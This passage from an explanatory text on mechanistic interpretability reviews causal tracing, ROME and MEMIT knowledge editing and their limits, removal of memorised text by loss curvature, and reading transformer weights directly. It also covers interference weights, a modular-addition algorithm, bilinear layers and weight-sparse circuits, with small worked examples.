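3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen layer and token. If this makes "Seattle" more likely again, that activation helps to carry the fact.

The researchers tested 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. When they prevented the MLPs at that token from responding to restored activations, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped.

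Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any given fact.

They tested this account with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes an MLP's second weight matrix. This matrix turns the activations of the MLP's neurons into the MLP's output. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, as the matrix W did for the two landmarks.

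The key for a subject is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of its name, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. Meng and colleagues average because the pattern varies with the preceding words, the same variation that worried Davies. To find the value, they search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. They also penalise vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still represents the subject as the same kind of thing.

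If k\* is the key and v\* the new value, the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W·k\*) / ((C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ·k\*).

Λ is proportional to the difference between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now. C is the sum of k·kᵀ over many other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. C steers the change away from directions that other keys often use, so that the edit disturbs their values as little as possible. In the landmark example, C is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and the formula gives the edit shown above. The added matrix has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this may help auditors identify the edited layer from the weights.

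Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, one at a time. They measured how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, both on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it. They also checked nearby subjects for which the old answer was correct, where it should have stayed more probable. The percentages of successful cases were:

| Model and edit | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Nearby subjects |
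|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME edited GPT-2 XL's weights to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new facts equally well, but the model often gave the new answer for other subjects too.

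Budding reads these scores as preliminary evidence of causal common factors. Editing one fact changed the answers to paraphrases, as expected if a single mechanism produced them all, and mostly left answers about other facts unchanged. She says both scores would be 100 per cent if the network were systematic for all inputs. However, the unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 78.1 per cent on nearby subjects, presumably because it didn't know all of those facts. ROME lowered this by 2.7 points, so most of the shortfall existed before the edit.

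### Whether an edit finds the stored fact

The paraphrase scores are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME writes a new association triggered by the subject's name, rather than only altering an existing mechanism. Because the paraphrases contain the same name, the edit could carry over to them whatever mechanisms the model used before.

Suppose each separate process in the memorising network adds 2 to the score for "Paris" on its own prompt about the Eiffel Tower. We then add a connection that detects the words "Eiffel Tower" and adds 5 to the score for "Berlin". Every prompt about the tower now gives "Berlin", and the answers about other landmarks stay the same. Generalisation and specificity are both perfect, but the edit created a common factor that the original network lacked. If we remove the new connection, all the old answers return.

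Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested more directly whether edits work where facts are stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME at nine layers. If knowledge has to be edited where it is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

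Causal tracing results did not predict where edits would succeed. ROME achieved, on average, over 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the range of layers normally edited, yet edits within that range still changed them.

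Scores were so close to the maximum that little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much of the variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject with added noise, the same kind of input that causal tracing uses.

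These results are consistent with some of the original study's findings. Meng and colleagues compared averages and found that edits generalise best in the middle layers, where tracing effects also peak. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, which is the comparison needed to test a claim about where a *particular* fact is stored. They also accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token.

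Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. For example, if layer 5 adds (2, 0) to the residual stream, in favour of "Paris", an edited layer 17 can add (−2, 2). The sum is then (0, 2), in favour of "Berlin", although the weights in layer 5 haven't changed. They hypothesise that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

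Tracing and editing also test different things. Tracing restores activations, so it can show where the forward pass carries explicit content, but not which weights produced it. An edit can show that certain weights can control an answer. Neither result establishes that those weights held the original fact, or that the fact had only one location. Budding notes that tracing may miss the relevant common factor, which may extend over several layers.

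A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where knowledge was stored. It counts against the view that facts in a network are too entangled to change separately, since ROME changed thousands of facts, each in a separate copy of the model, with little effect on neighbouring facts. Testing Davies's claim about the unedited model requires disabling or altering an existing component without writing in a new answer.

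### What edited models do with a new fact

If an edit changed the mechanism behind a fact, the model should be able to use the new fact in other ways. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent editing methods derived from ROME on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One edit changed the first language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model correctly completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also gives "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

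For MEMIT, a well-known successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once, the percentages of prompts that Llama completed with the new answer were:

| Set of facts | Ordinary prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 |

An edit doesn't always make a model ignore "not". On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts, depending on the method, though the edits also worked less often on that set. Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four sets is therefore too strong.

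Where the edit acts helps explain the failures on the other sets. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" can't depend on a "not" that comes later. The edited weights add the same vector there with or without the negation, and later layers have to combine the two. The same restriction applies to facts learned in pretraining. But ROME and its successors choose their vectors by searching for ones that produce the intended next word. Such a vector might encode that Darrieux's first language is English, or it might only push the model towards saying "English".

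Unedited models can also mishandle negation. Measuring how much the edits contribute would require comparing these rates with how often an unedited model outputs "French" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

Liu and colleagues also edited the models with negated statements. After MEMIT had edited statements such as "is not English" into Llama, the model still gave the negated answer to ordinary prompts in 81.5 per cent of cases on Multi-CounterFact. This fits the idea that these methods mainly link a name to a word, and that the words between them have little effect.

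In another test, the edited models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT made Qwen produce the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time, but Qwen judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy was below 15 per cent on Wiki-Counterfact and MQuAKE. True-or-false accuracy was lower than edit success in 32 of 36 comparisons across the nine methods and four sets of facts.

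Davies's standard allows two explanations. The unedited model may have had separate mechanisms for completing a sentence about Darrieux's language and for judging one, in which case the edit changed only the first. Or it may have had one mechanism for both, which the edit bypassed. Edit scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right, but both explanations count against the view that the edit rewrote a single stored belief. They also illustrate in practice the complaint that tacit knowledge is less widely usable than belief.

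A further test is whether an edit carries over to implied facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin should also place it in Germany. Budding cites a case in which an edited model's output was consistent with the new location, describing a walk to the tower that would pass the Brandenburg Gate. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, and *ALOE* (2026) lists failure to carry over to implied facts among the documented faults of current editors. It also lists disturbing other facts about the subject and damaging knowledge outside the intended scope.

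When an edit doesn't carry over to related facts, the failure is hard to interpret. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin still places it in France, it may have stored the country separately from the city, so that even a perfect edit to the city would leave the country unchanged. Or it may normally work out the country from a representation of Paris, and the edit only made the word "Berlin" more likely. The failure is evidence of how the original knowledge was organised only in the first case. Meng and colleagues found that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change the reverse statement. This is consistent with the reversal curse, but it could also be because each edit was built around only one of the two subjects.

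*ALOE* treats what an edit should write and which activations should receive it as separate problems. An edit to a person's birthplace, for instance, has to apply to every way of asking about the birthplace, but not to questions about the person's employer. This is close to Davies's condition of syntactic structure, since both require something that distinguishes all inputs of one kind from other inputs. A key based only on the person's name doesn't do this, because the name also appears in questions about the employer.

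*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that methods that first locate a fact and then edit it are precise for small batches but suffer from interference as edits accumulate. The landmark matrix gives a reason to expect this, since each new fact leaves fewer directions in which an edit can avoid affecting the others.

Editing research still relies on the original picture of MLPs as the main store of factual knowledge. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), for example, assumes this and defines an edit as a change that turns W·k into a new value. This can be a useful way to design an editor even if the old fact was stored elsewhere, so the editor's success isn't evidence that MLPs stored it.

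### Removing weights that few inputs use

Edits that only remove something avoid part of this problem, because they don't supply a new answer. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of MLP weight matrices to separate memorised text from more general abilities.

Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. They argue that when curvature is averaged over many texts, it is higher in directions the texts share than in directions used to memorise single texts, even though earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the others, while another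 has a curvature of 1 for every text. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the shared direction has the higher average curvature.

Computing the full curvature of a large model isn't feasible. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs two matrices for each layer:

A = E[a·aᵀ] and G = E[g·gᵀ],

where a is the vector of activations entering the layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They estimated both from about 20 million tokens. If v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, and u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, the weight matrix is a sum of rank-one components,

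W = Σ C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ·W·v_j,

and the estimated curvature of each component's direction is λ_i·μ_j. A component has high curvature if typical text both activates its input direction and makes the loss sensitive to its output direction. So this is a method for dividing up weights, but it needs activations and gradients to decide where to divide them.

The researchers applied this edit to OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion weights. In three late layers, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The share of a set of memorised passages that the model could continue word for word fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose their settings, it fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary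 text.

Abilities that seem to depend on general procedures survived much better. The edited model kept the following shares of its original scores:

| Kind of task | Score retained, per cent |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

In one word problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This fits the lookup table Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, since each entry is useful for only a small share of inputs. The edited model lost little accuracy on facts about common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but its accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

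The results suggest that recitation and reasoning depend on partly different components of the same matrices. They are better evidence about the original model than a successful ROME edit, because the removed components were already there and removing them damaged some abilities much more than others. They also count against a strong form of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's view, in which everything stored in the weights would have to be active together.

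Curvature may not be the only way to find this division. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which split the weight matrices in one layer without using activations or gradients and dropped the smallest singular values. It reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, almost the same as the curvature method. In a version of the model with one billion weights, the curvature method was clearly better on quotations, with recitation at 27.7 per cent compared with 39.6 per cent for the simpler edit.

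The researchers also don't claim to have erased the memorised text completely, and they expect that some of it could return after further training. They acknowledge that components with low average curvature might implement precise, sophisticated procedures instead of memorised items. For example, a component that implements a grammatical rule for a language found in one text in 100,000 could have very low average curvature, yet be a causal common factor in every sentence of that language. A component could therefore unite all the cases of one rule even if the model rarely uses it across all its text.

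Removing thousands of components together can't show that any one of them is a causal common factor. To show that, researchers would have to disable a single component and check that the transitions of one pattern fail together while other transitions continue.

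## Reading weight matrices directly

Researchers can learn from a network's weights without editing them. They can multiply weight matrices together and read the result, sometimes without running the network. Products whose inputs and outputs are both tokens are the easiest to read, because tokens come with labels.

### Attention heads as tables

Elhage and colleagues took this approach with transformers that have one attention layer and no MLPs. Such a model's scores for the next token are a sum of contributions from separate paths. One path runs straight from the embedding, W_E, to the unembedding, W_U. Each attention head adds another path, which two tables describe:

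W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E and W_Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·W_E.

The product containing W_O·W_V shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. The product containing W_Q and W_K shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, before softmax turns these attention scores into shares.

Suppose a model knows only the tokens "Darcy", "Bingley" and "Mr", and its residual stream has two dimensions:

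| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Bingley | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mr | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The model has one head, with W_O·W_V = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]. This matrix discards the first number in a vector and triples the second, so it turns the embedding of "Darcy" into (0, 3). Multiplying (0, 3) by the three unembedding vectors gives 3, −3 and 0. Doing the same for every token gives the whole table:

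| Token attended to | Effect on "Darcy" | Effect on "Bingley" | Effect on "Mr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bingley | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mr | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let W_Qᵀ·W_K be [[−2, 0], [0, 0]]. The token "Mr" then has an attention score of 2 for either surname and −2 for "Mr". If the text is "Mr Darcy Mr", softmax gives "Darcy" 96 per cent of the last token's attention. As a result, the head adds about 2.9 to the next-token score for "Darcy" and subtracts 2.9 from the score for "Bingley". The direct path from "Mr" adds 1 to both surnames, so it predicts that a surname comes next, and the head favours the one that has already appeared.

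Before choosing any text, we can read from the tables the rule that a surname mentioned earlier is likely to return after "Mr". When the model runs, its activations encode "Darcy", but none of them encodes this rule.

The real tables contained many rules of this kind. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which raises the score of any token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying by computing each table's eigenvalues. In the example, the table multiplies a vector with 1 for "Darcy" and −1 for "Bingley" by 6. A positive eigenvalue like this means that a set of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree, although positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token. Other entries made sense only with background knowledge. For example, attending to "Israel" after the token "K" raised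 the score of "nes", which continues the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

The tables also explained some errors that would look strange to someone who saw only the model's output. A head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its attention depends on "keep" and the current word, while its effect on the output depends only on "keep" and the next word, so it can't represent a rule that involves all three words.

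With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where a person can look up any entry but can't keep them all in mind. A single entry can also mislead, since a head may have a zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

Models with two attention layers can follow more general rules, because heads in the second layer can read what earlier heads wrote. An *induction head* uses this to continue repeated text. A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the position of "Sally" holds a record of "Aunt", so the head attends there and raises "Sally". If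 W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the first-layer head, the table

W_Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·W_O′·W_V′·W_E

shows which current tokens match which records. Large entries along its diagonal mean that the same mechanism works for nearly every token. This is the sort of rule that attribution graphs miss when they take attention patterns as fixed, though a large model's heads may be less tidy.

### MLPs as memories

MLPs are harder to read because of the nonlinear function in the middle. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, suggested treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. If k_i is the row of weights leading into neuron i, and v_i is the column leading out of it, the MLP computes

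Σ σ(k_i·h + b_i)·v_i,

leaving out the final bias. The key k_i determines when the entry is active, and the value v_i is what it then adds to the residual stream. In the price network, the only key is 1 and its value is −0.1. ROME relies on a related picture, but its key is the activity of all the neurons together.

Multiplying a value by the unembedding gives a score for every token, which shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues found that in upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the next token in the text that most activated its key far more often than chance, though still in a small minority of cases. In lower layers, the two hardly ever matched. Geva and colleagues read the values from the weights but interpreted the keys by finding the training texts that most activated each neuron. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023), Dar, Geva and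 colleagues also translated keys and attention weights into tokens, so that both a neuron's key and its value could be interpreted without running the model on any text.

We can add a neuron with the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0) to the three-token model. Multiplying the key by the embeddings gives 1 for each surname and −1 for "Mr", so the neuron is active on surnames. Multiplying the value by the unembeddings gives −2 for each surname and 2 for "Mr", so the neuron makes "Mr" more likely after a surname.

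This translation assumes that vectors deep inside a model still use the same directions as its tokens. If a neuron in an early layer writes something that only later layers read, its list of promoted tokens could look meaningless even though the neuron matters. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often replace neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder and read the weights between those features. But they learn the features from activations, so this way of reading weights is no longer independent of activations.

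### Weights that serve no function

Even if the features were perfect, some weights between them would be meaningless. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly explain that a model with more features than dimensions has to make them share directions. This arrangement, called superposition, creates interference weights, which connect unrelated features.

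Consider two features that share a single dimension, one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative. The network should simply pass each feature on. Writing the features into the dimension and reading them out again gives the virtual weights

[[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

If only the first feature is active, the result is (1, −1), and a ReLU turns it into the correct answer, (1, 0). The weight of −1 between the features is as large in magnitude as the weights that carry each feature to its own output, but it makes no difference as long as the features are never active together. If both are active, they cancel and the network loses them. Someone who read only the matrix would conclude that each feature exists partly to suppress the other.

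Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy models on the same task from different random starting points. The useful weights were consistently positive in both models, while the interference weights of one were unrelated to those of the other. This suggests that comparing such models could help tell the two kinds of weights apart. Discarding small weights wasn't enough in more complicated toy models, because the two kinds overlapped in size.

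Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a one-layer transformer trained on text. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest weight from "IN" on the direct path from embedding to unembedding goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the path are tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't have caused the interference.

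The researchers sorted the weights by measuring how much each one changes the model's output and whether removing it makes predictions better or worse. The "utions" weight affected the output about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from "IN" did, because other paths counteracted it. Still, a weight's size was sometimes informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

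Interference was only part of the problem. The model has 2.9 million weights, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. But almost half of the connections in a random sample improved predictions on average, which leaves tens of millions of useful connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that another way of dividing up the computation would need far fewer.

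Interference makes it harder to claim that weights reveal knowledge without any data. The researchers had to estimate each connection's effect over about 537 million tokens to find out which ones affect predictions on real text. Connections that don't affect those predictions may still matter for safety. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. They aren't fully convinced that alignment research can ignore interference.

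### An algorithm for modular addition

The clearest algorithm researchers have recovered from a trained network performs modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With 113 hours, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model first memorised those pairs, then began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 passes through them.

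The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which equal

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

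cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too low still scores 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too low scores about 1.4.

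Nanda and colleagues read the beginning and end of this algorithm from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding matrix and found that all but six frequencies were negligible. The later layers made significant use of five of them. They also multiplied the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix. The product consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder accounted for less than 0.55 per cent of the product's norm.

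The evidence for the middle of the algorithm came mostly from activations. When the researchers ran pairs of numbers through the network and projected the MLP's activations onto those ten directions, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the results. The attention patterns and the activations of individual neurons also rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

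The cosine and sine of the sum are explicit, because the activations encode them and the output weights use them. The trigonometric identities are implicit in how the layers transform these activations, and the algorithm doesn't need any activation to represent them. By Davies's standard, this is a better case of tacitly knowing *addition* than Claude 3.5 Haiku's collection of small rules, because each frequency contributes to every sum. But this network was unusually easy to study. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, so it didn't have to crowd them together, and the researchers could run it on every possible input.

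They also knew which mathematics to try. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the wrong transform can hide the structure in a network's weights, using networks trained on modular *multiplication*. Earlier researchers had applied the Fourier transform that suits addition, found that the networks used all frequencies, and took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. The paper applies a transform suited to multiplication and finds that the embedding uses only a few frequencies and that the algorithm converts multiplication into addition. This works because every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number. With 7 hours on the clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1.

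Two networks that have learned addition can have different weights. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up using. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. A finding from one network's weights therefore can't be assumed to hold for other networks without checking them.

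### Layers without a nonlinear function

Nanda and colleagues needed activations for the middle of their algorithm partly because ReLU prevents anyone from simply multiplying the MLP's two matrices together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed this obstacle by changing the layer. A bilinear layer multiplies an input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. All of its outputs are sums of products of two inputs. For any output direction, one symmetric matrix Q therefore describes the whole computation:

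xᵀ·Q·x = Σ λ_i·(v_i·x)²,

where the v_i are the eigenvectors of Q and the λ_i are its eigenvalues. Researchers can compute both without running the network, and often only a few of the eigenvalues are large.

Suppose an output should be active only when two features, p and q, are both present. The simplest solution is their product, and

p·q = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)².

The matrix for this output has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, which give a positive and a negative term. The two terms cancel if only one feature is present, and only the positive term is left if both are present.

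Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One of its features promotes positive words such as "good" after words such as "not". It activates when a negation occurs together with features that would otherwise promote negative words. Two eigenvalues of the feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only those two had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation on inputs where the feature was active. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but in larger models, too, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features fairly well.

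Their results for images are a purer case of reading weights. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the ten output directions already have labels, so the method doesn't need any images. The main eigenvectors for the digit 5 looked like parts of a 5, such as its top stroke. In networks trained without precautions against overfitting, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used such patterns to design masks that made the classifier mistake one digit for another.

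They also trained a bilinear network on a task from an interpretability contest, in which the correct label depended on how closely an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A single eigenvector revealed the target picture. Those who solved the contest earlier had needed the data and a hint, but they were working on the original network, where the bilinear method doesn't apply.

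For language models, the method still depends on activations, because the researchers took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. It also requires a model built with bilinear layers. These layers seem to reduce performance only slightly, with equal loss for the same training time and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. But most current models pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function, so the equation doesn't hold exactly for them.

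### Training models with few weights

Researchers can also keep the usual layers and force most of the weights to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code this way. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could still do the task when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. At equal performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models.

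One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron is active for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the model in total, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

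Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused the model to make errors, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

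Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes its predictions worse, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way. As an alternative, they trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, and had some early success steering the ordinary model by changing the sparse one.

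Finding a small circuit doesn't guarantee that the full model uses it. Drori repeated the work in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to say "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another test, the model had to choose the right pronoun for the first of two characters, and the search used only sentences in which the characters were of opposite sex. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both characters were of the same sex, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Those circuits apparently chose the pronoun that didn't match the second character's sex, which works only when the two characters differ. Drori blames the search,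 not the sparse training. The circuit keeps the model's own weights, but removing everything around them can change what they do.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. In their strictest test, they found reliable rules for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6 per cent from another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent from two ordinary models.

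Each rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and finding the rule required running the model many times. The low figures for ordinary models also suggest that a single entry in a weight matrix is usually the wrong unit to interpret.
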